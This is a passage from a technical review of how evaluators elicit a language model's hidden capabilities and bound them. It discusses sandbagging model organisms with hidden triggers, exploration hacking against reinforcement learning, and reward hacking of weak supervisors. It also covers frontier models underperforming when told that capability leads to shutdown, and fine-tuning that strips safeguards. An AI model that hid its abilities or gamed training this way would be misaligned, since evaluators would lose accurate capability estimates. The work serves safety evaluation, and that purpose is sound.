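To choose the heads, however, the researchers needed runs in which the model was answering honestly. *Reference-Grafting* also requires about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged runs. Such runs are easy to get with a model organism, but an evaluator who suspects a model of choosing on its own to sandbag has no run that is known to be honest.

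### A blind test

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones.

Both sandbaggers were copies of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The "password" that unlocked Oak was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text describing the available tools.

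The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Prompts were misleading because they often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

Once the rules allowed training, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task from the evaluation. This revealed Cedar's hidden performance on every task they tried. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking tasks, but in a test after the game, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, because the training also improved some honest models. This confusion matters little to an evaluator who wants an upper bound, because they need the highest score the model can reach, whether or not the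 earlier low score was deliberate.

Oak also shows a limit to the carry-over that Greenblatt and colleagues found. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking tasks and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Training Oak on tasks other than hacking did almost nothing for its hacking score. In the 2024 experiments, the model was locked on the tasks used for demonstrations, so learning to answer them required removing the lock. Oak was locked only on hacking, so learning to answer other tasks well did not require removing the lock. An evaluator therefore can't assume that training a model on a harmless task will also unlock a dangerous one.

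For the same reason, methods that worked before can fail on a new model. Hofstätter and colleagues had some success with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, but it did not unlock Cedar or Oak. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier work used training examples much closer to the test questions.

### Training with a supervisor weaker than the model

A single correct demonstration is easy to produce for a school exam, but may not exist for research that no human can yet do. Ryd and colleagues (2026), from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, examined whether teachers that know less than the model can still unlock its hidden capabilities. The Decoder reports the results in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

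The red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers to olympiad mathematics, hard science and competitive programming problems when its system prompt told it to. It did so in up to 90 percent of cases. The blue team had ten verified answers and a weak supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which could supply example answers or grade the model's. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare the model against them.

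| Training | Material | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85 to 94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ten verified answers | 83 to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | grades from a weak supervisor | almost none |
| Reinforcement learning | ten verified answers | fails |
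| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | a weak supervisor, including Llama 3.1 8B | 88 to 99% |

Reinforcement learning failed in different ways depending on how answers were graded. With a weak supervisor, the model engaged in reward hacking: it learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor believed, which raised its rewards without improving its accuracy. With ten verified answers, there was no grader to fool, but the model hardly ever produced a correct answer, so training had almost no correct behavior to reinforce.

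Supervised fine-tuning helped even when its examples were poor, because it disrupted the model's tendency to answer wrongly. The model then produced some correct answers during reinforcement learning, and training made such answers more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect, in which a few mediocre demonstrations made later reinforcement learning faster and often more successful.

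Much of the recovery depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When the researchers gave one version cues that revealed the difference, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88 to 36 percent on mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the earlier progress, as the model learned to answer correctly in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

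If the evaluators can check the answers, a model that cooperates during training reveals its capability through its training scores. This strategy therefore conceals a capability only if nobody can grade the work well, which is the situation Ryd and colleagues set out to study.

### Exploration hacking

The failure with ten verified answers is an example of what Hubinger called exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues' account of a widely used algorithm, GRPO, shows why it can work. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each one with the group's average. In its standard form, the push given to attempt i is

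A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is no difference to learn from and the push is zero. Suppose the group has eight attempts and the model answers correctly one time in five. About 83 percent of groups then contain at least one success. If it answers correctly one time in a thousand, fewer than 1 percent do, and the training run looks like that of a model without the ability.

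Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to follow particular strategies for doing badly. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, they told one version to choose wrong answers and another to choose the shortest answer. Reinforcement learning raised the first version's accuracy from 25 percent, which is chance, to over 50 percent. The second version's accuracy did not improve, even though it followed its rule only 80 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the first. The first version can pick any of three wrong answers and sometimes picks the right one by mistake, which gives reinforcement learning a success to reward. The second tends to give the same answer every time it attempts a question, so most attempts earn the same reward whether that answer is right or wrong, and there is little to learn from.

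Other versions underperformed only in certain contexts, so the researchers could confirm that the models still had the ability. One wrote faulty code whenever it saw a line importing Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. It passed about 65 percent of test cases without that line and about 20 percent with it. Reinforcement learning recovered the ability in a lightly trained version of this model but not in a heavily trained one.

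Another version had a search tool and did badly on biology questions tagged "eval" by using vague search queries such as "biology studies". Reinforcement learning taught it to search more often, but its accuracy fell on the tagged questions and rose on the untagged ones.

Reinforcement learning did worse in Jang and colleagues' experiments than in the 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to imitate a weaker model, which sometimes gets things right by luck, whereas Jang and colleagues trained theirs on rules for failing. The type of reward also matters. If a program earns partial credit for each test it passes, different attempts earn different scores, and the algorithm can reinforce the better ones. Jang and colleagues found that models had more trouble resisting training on such tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

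Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on what the model tries, defeated every lock they tested it on. On the tagged biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy from 80 to 98 percent. The heavily trained coding model needed about 100 steps of training on solutions written by a smaller Qwen model. Monitors that read the models' outputs also distinguished the exploration hackers from models that were merely weak. Adding noise to the weights partly broke the lock.

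Jang and colleagues tested whether ordinary models would do this without such training. They told frontier models that they were being trained with reinforcement learning and that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When given minimal information, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or underperformed for safety reasons. When given a full explanation and a ready-made strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

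In another experiment, 12 models had to find the information in files. A judge model classified 23 percent of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained all of it, and 18 percent when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about exploration hacking but lack the natural propensity to do it. That conclusion seems a little generous given the 18 percent. However, the models weren't being trained during the experiment, so it doesn't show that they could keep up the strategy through a real training run.

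### From recovery rates to a ceiling

Suppose that an elicitation method recovers at least a fraction ρ of the gap in every case to which it applies. Rearranging the formula for R then gives an upper bound on the hidden score:

t ≤ l + (s − l) / ρ

Let ρ be the smallest fraction of the gap between a model's initial score and its hidden score that an elicitation method recovers. If a model scores 20 percent before elicitation and 24 percent after it, the hidden score is at most about 24.4 percent when ρ = 0.9 and at most 30 percent when ρ = 0.4. If the method sometimes recovers nothing, ρ is zero and there is no bound. Reinforcement learning gives no bound because of exploration hacking. An incapable model would produce a flat training curve, but so would the model that always picked the shortest answer. Supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations does much better, but a value of ρ measured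 on model organisms is useful only if it also holds for real models.

The topline in the formula is also only a lower bound on the model's ability, because it is the score that researchers got with the password. Training on one demonstration always took Cedar above its password score. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks from one demonstration, but only 13 from its password. Not all of these gains reflect hidden skill. At noughts and crosses, for example, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Whether or not such gains are new learning, full recovery means only that a method reached the score the researchers already knew about, and the model may still have abilities that they missed.

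### Are artificial locks too easy?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways their password-locked models may differ from real ones. A password lock can be a simple rule inside the network, while a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. The strong answers may also be unusually easy to elicit, since the researchers had just trained the model to produce them. In support of this worry, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks even when they fine-tuned a locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating, which suggests the lock was weak.

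To see whether a deeper lock would hold, they also trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still took few demonstrations.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success on an easily unlocked model reflects the model's weakness more than the method's strength. They want model organisms that withhold only what the overseer could not find alone, resist elicitation, and demonstrably keep the knowledge they withhold. Without the last property, elicitation might fail only because training had destroyed the knowledge.

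Finke and colleagues built such a model to search code for security flaws. It reports the easy flaws and withholds the kinds that its overseer, a much smaller model, rarely finds. They check that it still finds the hard flaws by looking for them in its private reasoning, which the team doing the elicitation can't see. They also trained it to withstand several elicitation methods, including repeated questioning and further training on unrelated text. It then resisted a method it hadn't been prepared for, fine-tuning on ordinary chat written in the style of a pirate, which had removed sandbagging from other model organisms. They rate its resistance to training as only partial and do not claim that it would withstand arbitrary methods.

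Hardening a model in this way can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism should be as capable as the model it came from, since researchers can learn little about undamaged models by studying a damaged one. Several earlier projects measured how reliably the planted behaviour appeared but did not report whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

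Artificial models can still refute the general claim behind using fine-tuning to find a ceiling, which is that training will bring out any ability the model has. One counterexample is enough, whether or not it arose naturally. Oak is a counterexample to the idea that training on any task unlocks all the others, and the shortest-answer model is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning always finds an ability the model has. Artificial cases can also be harder than natural ones, because the red team may know the evaluators' methods, as in the study by Ryd and colleagues.

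No number of successes proves that a method works in general, but success on many different kinds of lock makes it less likely that the method depends on some quirk of one of them. Greenblatt and colleagues changed the weak model being imitated and replaced the password with a switch between English and Spanish, and fine-tuning still worked. *Reference-Grafting* tests five kinds of lock, including one produced by reinforcement learning.

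The number of models in a study can overstate how varied they are. *A Causal Model* uses 48 locked models, but they come from three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four types of lock, and its main experiments use multiple-choice questions from a single science test. Testing five copies of a lock that differ only in their random seed shows that a result is repeatable, but it adds very little evidence about a much larger model that hides an ability for reasons of its own.

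## Fine-tuning and weight changes as estimates of the worst case

In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning recovered planted capabilities better than the other methods. A real model has no password that unlocks its hidden capabilities, so evaluators can't check how much a method has missed. They can, however, have a skilled, well-funded team train the model specifically for a task. If the model still fails, people with less money, less data or no access to the weights will probably fail too, so the team's score is an approximate ceiling. This estimate doesn't require understanding how the model works.

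To make the assumption exact, let e* be the team's effort, and let δ be the largest amount by which any other method in E beats it. Then

C(E) ≤ score(M, e*) + δ

This holds by definition, so it is useful only with evidence that δ is small. There is some reason to expect a small δ, because a prompt changes only the model's input, whereas training can change what the model does with any input. The best possible weights should therefore do at least as well as the best possible prompt. But real training runs don't find the best possible weights, and they sometimes damage the model, so an evaluator should keep the higher of the scores from before and after training.

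Training also takes a lot of resources, because each dangerous task needs its own run. Redwood Research contrasts it with prompting a "helpful-only" model, one that complies with any request. Developers can use one such model to test many capabilities.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the model refused harmful requests, which is little guide to what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tried to fine-tune the models as an attacker would, before attackers could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

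The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it for biology with a web browser and for cybersecurity with a computer terminal. The cybersecurity training used 264 of the easier capture-the-flag tasks, and they kept the professional-level tasks for the final test.

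The baseline for comparison was o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss improved substantially on the biology tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could browse the web. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below o3 on the others. The two models did about equally well on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks.

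Cybersecurity training had little effect. The gain on professional tasks was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

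A flat reinforcement learning curve is weak evidence by itself that a model has reached its ceiling, but the researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and that did not help either. None of the additional methods they tried in cybersecurity, including choosing the best of several possible next steps, added more than four percentage points.

The model's failures weaken this estimate of the worst case. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and a better scaffold might correct these faults. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training sets small, and that further pre-training on material OpenAI had filtered out might raise the scores. They also estimate from a fitted curve that 367 attempts per task would bring the model to 75 percent on the professional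 challenges. The ceiling therefore applies to the methods of mid-2025 and a limited number of attempts, while the weights remain available for later methods.

### Does tampering predict attacks nobody has tried?

OpenAI had no way to measure δ, because it could not know which methods it had missed. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, came closer to measuring it by comparing many attacks on the same models. They compare testing a model by tampering with it to designing a building to withstand loads well beyond those expected. If changing a model's weights or activations doesn't bring out a capability, a prompt probably won't either.

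The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight methods of unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that has both harmless and harmful uses. Eight checkpoints from each method, plus one model published by another team, made 65 models. The researchers attacked each model with five methods that search for an effective prompt and six that tamper with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

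The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best checkpoint from four of the eight methods. Random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
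| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator using only prompts would have estimated the Representation Rerouting model's score at 28 percent, close to random guessing, but tampering could raise it to 66 percent.

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. They then tested a prompt attack that AISI had developed privately and most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. For five models, then, a single new attack exceeded the ceiling set by fine-tuning, and the count does not show by how much. The original model is another reason for caution, because the best prompt raised its score by five points and the best tampering attack raised it by only one.

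An attack that sets a high ceiling does not necessarily show which models are more vulnerable to prompt attacks. The success of prompt attacks correlated more reliably with that of milder tampering, such as disturbing the activations, pruning, or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The correlations were weaker for AISI's attack, and only those with pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning remained clear. Che and colleagues also used a few known attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks. Adding tampering to the predictors modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

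The researchers saw the same tendency in nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning usually got more compliance than prompts did. But all their models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most of the 65 are successive snapshots of eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would. WMDP-Bio is also multiple-choice, and hidden answers to multiple-choice questions are easier to elicit than hidden skill at longer tasks.

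### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is a useful test of the method because the developer has tried to remove a capability and the ordinary score suggests success. In Che and colleagues' experiments, unlearning took very little fine-tuning to undo, and no fine-tuning attack used more than 16 weight updates or 128 examples. Every unlearning method that left the model generally usable lost more than 30 percentage points of its apparent effect under the best attack. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 points.

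Only the Tamper Attack Resistance model still scored low after attack, but it also had trouble writing fluently, so its low score may reflect general damage as much as the removal of biology knowledge.

The fine-tuning text consisted of biology papers, so the model could have learned some of the recovered answers from them, but it could learn little from a single update. More likely, unlearning had mostly kept the model from using the knowledge to answer, and the knowledge was still in the weights. An evaluator who sees near-random scores after unlearning should therefore not report that the capability is gone.

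### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The objection that fine-tuning teaches new knowledge becomes serious with longer training. A model that scores 20 percent before training and 60 percent after may have had the skill all along or may have learned it from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why this difference matters for safety. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching one the model lacks requires more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

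Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell whether it elicited a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Researchers have instead tried to measure how much the training had to add to the model.

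*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) restricts how many of the model's parameters may change during fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, and this pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

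A rough calculation shows why this is evidence of latent skill. A 32-bit parameter can hold at most 32 bits of new information, so 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is less than the text of this paragraph. Nobody could write instructions for advanced reasoning from scratch in that space, but it is plenty for redirecting a model towards something it can already do. The argument is weaker for the rest of the gap, because 10,000 parameters could store 40 kilobytes.

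The same examples can also have very different effects on different models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the examples had contained the whole skill, the smaller models should have gained more from them, so the large model presumably had most of the skill already.

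Donoway and colleagues measure the information directly. Suppose someone wants to send the correct answers in a training set to a colleague who has the same starting model. An answer costs few bits if the current model already expects it and many if it comes as a surprise, and both people train their copies on each answer before going on to the next. The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

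EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits the final model needs per new answer. Suppose a model trains on a thousand examples, and an answer takes 2 bits at the start and 0.5 at the end. If the number stays at 2 for ten examples and then drops at once, the total is 515 bits and the EDL is 515 − 500 = 15 bits. If it falls steadily over the whole thousand, the EDL is about 750 bits, so the model had to learn fifty times as much information to become equally good.

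EDL per example falls as the training set grows when training elicits a skill, but it may rise first when training teaches one, because the model needs to see several parts of the task before it can generalise. Donoway and colleagues preview a causal test of this, in which teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure across several model families and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example.

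EDL has limits that matter for dangerous capabilities. It averages over the test questions, so a rule that applies to one input in a thousand adds almost nothing, even if that input is the one that worries evaluators. It also depends on the training algorithm, and the current theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Early training examples may mainly teach the answer format, so evaluators should score only the answer. Donoway and colleagues consider it an open question whether EDL can predict a capability ceiling.

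Comparing a model's circuits before and after fine-tuning could show what has changed inside it, which counting parameters or bits does not. A researcher would identify the components that perform the task in the fine-tuned model and check whether they already performed the same computation in the original. If they did, and fine-tuning only strengthened their effect on the output, the skill was latent, but if the computation is new, the model learned the skill during fine-tuning.

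However, the comparison is reliable only if the circuits are complete. The backup heads in GPT-2 small did little until researchers disabled the heads that normally copy the name. A mechanism that seems new after training could likewise have been present but inactive before, and a researcher who had mapped only the active circuit would wrongly conclude that training had created it.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

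Developers now get much of their models' skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. If this training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, an evaluator could estimate the result without doing the training, by sampling many answers to each problem from the base model (the model before this training) and counting the problems it solves at least once.

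Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training does work this way. They used pass@k to compare base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

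Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning by hand to check whether lucky guesses could explain their success. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model solved, it had given a valid argument at least once. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on reasoning written by a stronger model produced a student that did better than its base model even with many attempts.

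Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the resulting ceiling is loose. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model scored over 40 points lower on one attempt than the base model did on 256 attempts. An evaluator who used the base model's score as a forecast would have greatly overestimated the results of those training runs.

For a particular task, the ceiling may also be too low. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the total still fell because more problems stopped being solvable. The total can thus fall even as the model solves new problems, and one of those may be the task the evaluator is worried about. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes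 the dispute and cites ProRL, a project that trained for much longer and reported solving problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling.

Results from training at a much larger scale partly support both views. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while performance on a single attempt kept improving. The paper attributes the early rise to reasoning patterns that were dormant in the base model. If so, even 1,024 attempts per problem had not revealed all of the base model's latent abilities.

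Outside help can also raise the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little guidance from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for the model, so that it occasionally succeeds and training can reward those successes. This improved the score at 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, claim that reinforcement learning extends the limit of what tool-using agents can do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information and gave each version 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base model had not solved and failed one that the base model had solved.

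This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about an even chance of failing all 64, so the untrained model may already have been able to solve some of the five. On 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a model can solve a few new problems without improving overall. More strikingly, supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions reduced the number of two-step search questions solved from 77 to 73. An evaluator who had tried only that kind of training would have recorded a lower score than the untrained model's.

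Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unsolvable", which in these experiments means unsolved in 64, 256 or 1,024 attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. Sampling the base model many times is a good way to find latent abilities that one attempt would miss, but it can't replace the training run when the people in question can train the model.

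### Which error matters for which decision

Overestimating what a model can do makes it less useful, because the developer withholds a harmless model or adds restrictions that get in the way of legitimate users, while underestimating it reduces safety. If fine-tuning teaches the model a skill, whether counting that skill makes the estimate too high depends on who will have access to the model.

For an open-weight release, E includes both the skills that training revealed and the skills it taught, as long as an attacker could afford the same training. Underestimating E is the serious mistake, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers therefore have reason to train the model harder than they expect an attacker to, and to treat a score just below the danger level as a failure.

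Suppose customers can only prompt a hosted model, and it scores 20 percent with good prompts and 60 percent after fine-tuning on thousands of solutions. The higher score probably overstates what customers can achieve. The overestimate is harmless if the developer's limit is 70 percent, because the model stays under it even at 60. If the limit is 50 percent, it is worth testing how little training the model needs to reach 60. If ten examples are enough, the skill was probably latent and a clever prompt might reach it, so the developer should plan for 60 percent. If the model needs the full set, a lower estimate is more reasonable, provided that nobody steals the weights.

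When a model's risk is judged by comparison with other models, underestimating the others overstates the risk. Wallace and colleagues asked how much gpt-oss would add to what open models could already do, but they did not fine-tune the other models. They probably underestimated those models and so made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one standing out.

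## Limits proved from a model's architecture

However hard a team trains a model, another team's training run might do better. A theorem about the model's architecture can rule this out because it holds for every setting of the weights. If no setting lets a model with that architecture do a task, neither fine-tuning nor prompting can make it do the task. E may then include any amount of training, but the theorem has to restrict something else, usually how much the model may write before it answers.

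The theorems below concern transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. One trip through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, which makes training fast, but a forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

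### One pass is a shallow computation

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what this design can compute. It compares the transformer with a logic circuit, which is a network of simple gates and is different from the circuits of interpretability research. The depth of a logic circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another. The gates here are threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially.

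A transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can provably solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside it have at most about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, and its feedforward networks need similarly little memory. Some limit on precision is necessary, since earlier proofs that transformers can compute any computable function relied on infinitely precise numbers.

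This theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but most of its applications do, because showing that a transformer can't solve a particular problem also requires showing that the problem lies outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, then no transformer can reliably solve systems of linear equations in one pass. If TC⁰ is smaller than NP, then no transformer can reliably decide in one pass whether a logical formula can be true. Computer scientists generally believe both conditions, but nobody has proved either.

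Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, regardless of input length. For such models, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives a stricter limit, the class AC⁰, whose circuits have "and", "or" and "not" gates instead of threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot decide whether most of n bits are 1, so this limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

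Adding blank padding tokens for the model to compute over doesn't help much. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Repeating the layers more times as the input grows lets these transformers solve problems outside TC⁰, assuming standard conjectures.

These limits all apply only when n is "large enough", and the theorems don't say how large that is. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. They studied two problems that, under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can't solve at every length. One is recognising a regular language, a pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check by reading the text once. The other is deciding whether two points in a network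 are connected.

| Layers | Longest text for any regular language | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 tokens | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 tokens | 2.1 billion points |

These figures imply that about four extra layers double the length of text the model can handle, and two extra layers double the size of the graph. An evaluator who knew only that "transformers can't solve graph connectivity" would badly underestimate an 80-layer model. The figures show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In experiments on regular languages, though, the depth models needed to learn the task closely matched the theory.

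### Looking up one fact through another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit with explicit numbers. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to compose two functions: g gives John's mother, and f gives her profession. Peng and colleagues consider a transformer with a single layer of H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. If

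H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

then the layer can't answer every such question correctly.

The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows whom the question is about and has to answer it. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell Xavier the value of g(x), the mother's name. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so her message has to describe the whole of f. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits.

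An attention head computes a weighted average of the information at all positions. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers to the numerator of that average and one to the denominator. At p bits per number, that is (d + 1)p bits per head and H(d + 1)p bits across all H heads. If the total is less than n log₂ n, two different functions produce the same message, and Xavier will answer some question incorrectly for at least one of them.

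For example, one layer with the dimensions of Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B has 4 heads with 256 numbers each. At 16-bit precision, H(d + 1)p = 4 × 257 × 16 = 16,448 bits. Since n log₂ n exceeds this value only when n is above about 1,550, the theorem sets no limit for shorter lists. At 32-bit precision, the threshold rises to nearly 2,900.

Above the threshold, let R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p be the shortfall in bits. Peng and colleagues show that the error rate ε, averaged over all possible functions and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n). This formula can never give more than a third, but it simplifies a stronger inequality in their proof,

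h(ε) + ε log₂ n ≥ R/n

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The table applies both to the 16-bit example.

| n | Bits needed | Minimum error, simple formula | Minimum error, stronger inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15,826 | no limit | no limit |
| 2,000 | 21,932 | 8% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 29% | 83% |

With 10,000 people, no weights could make this layer right more than about 17 percent of the time. The conversation argument can't prove a much lower limit, because Faye could use her 16,448 bits to send about 1,240 complete values of f, and Xavier would then be right at least 12 percent of the time. The limit depends on f being completely random. If most of the mothers were doctors, Faye would need far fewer bits to describe f.

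This is the sort of result that a safety evaluator would like to have, with a number for the best possible score and no assumption about training. Unfortunately, Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In a model with two layers, the first can find John's mother and the second can look up her profession, so the argument no longer applies. (Whether trained models really answer such questions in two steps is a matter for experiments on their circuits.)

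Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the limit to several layers without relying on any conjecture. Their task is a chain of L functions in which each step needs the result of the one before, and they prove that an L-layer transformer can't do it if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. The proof uses the fact that each position in these models can see only earlier positions.

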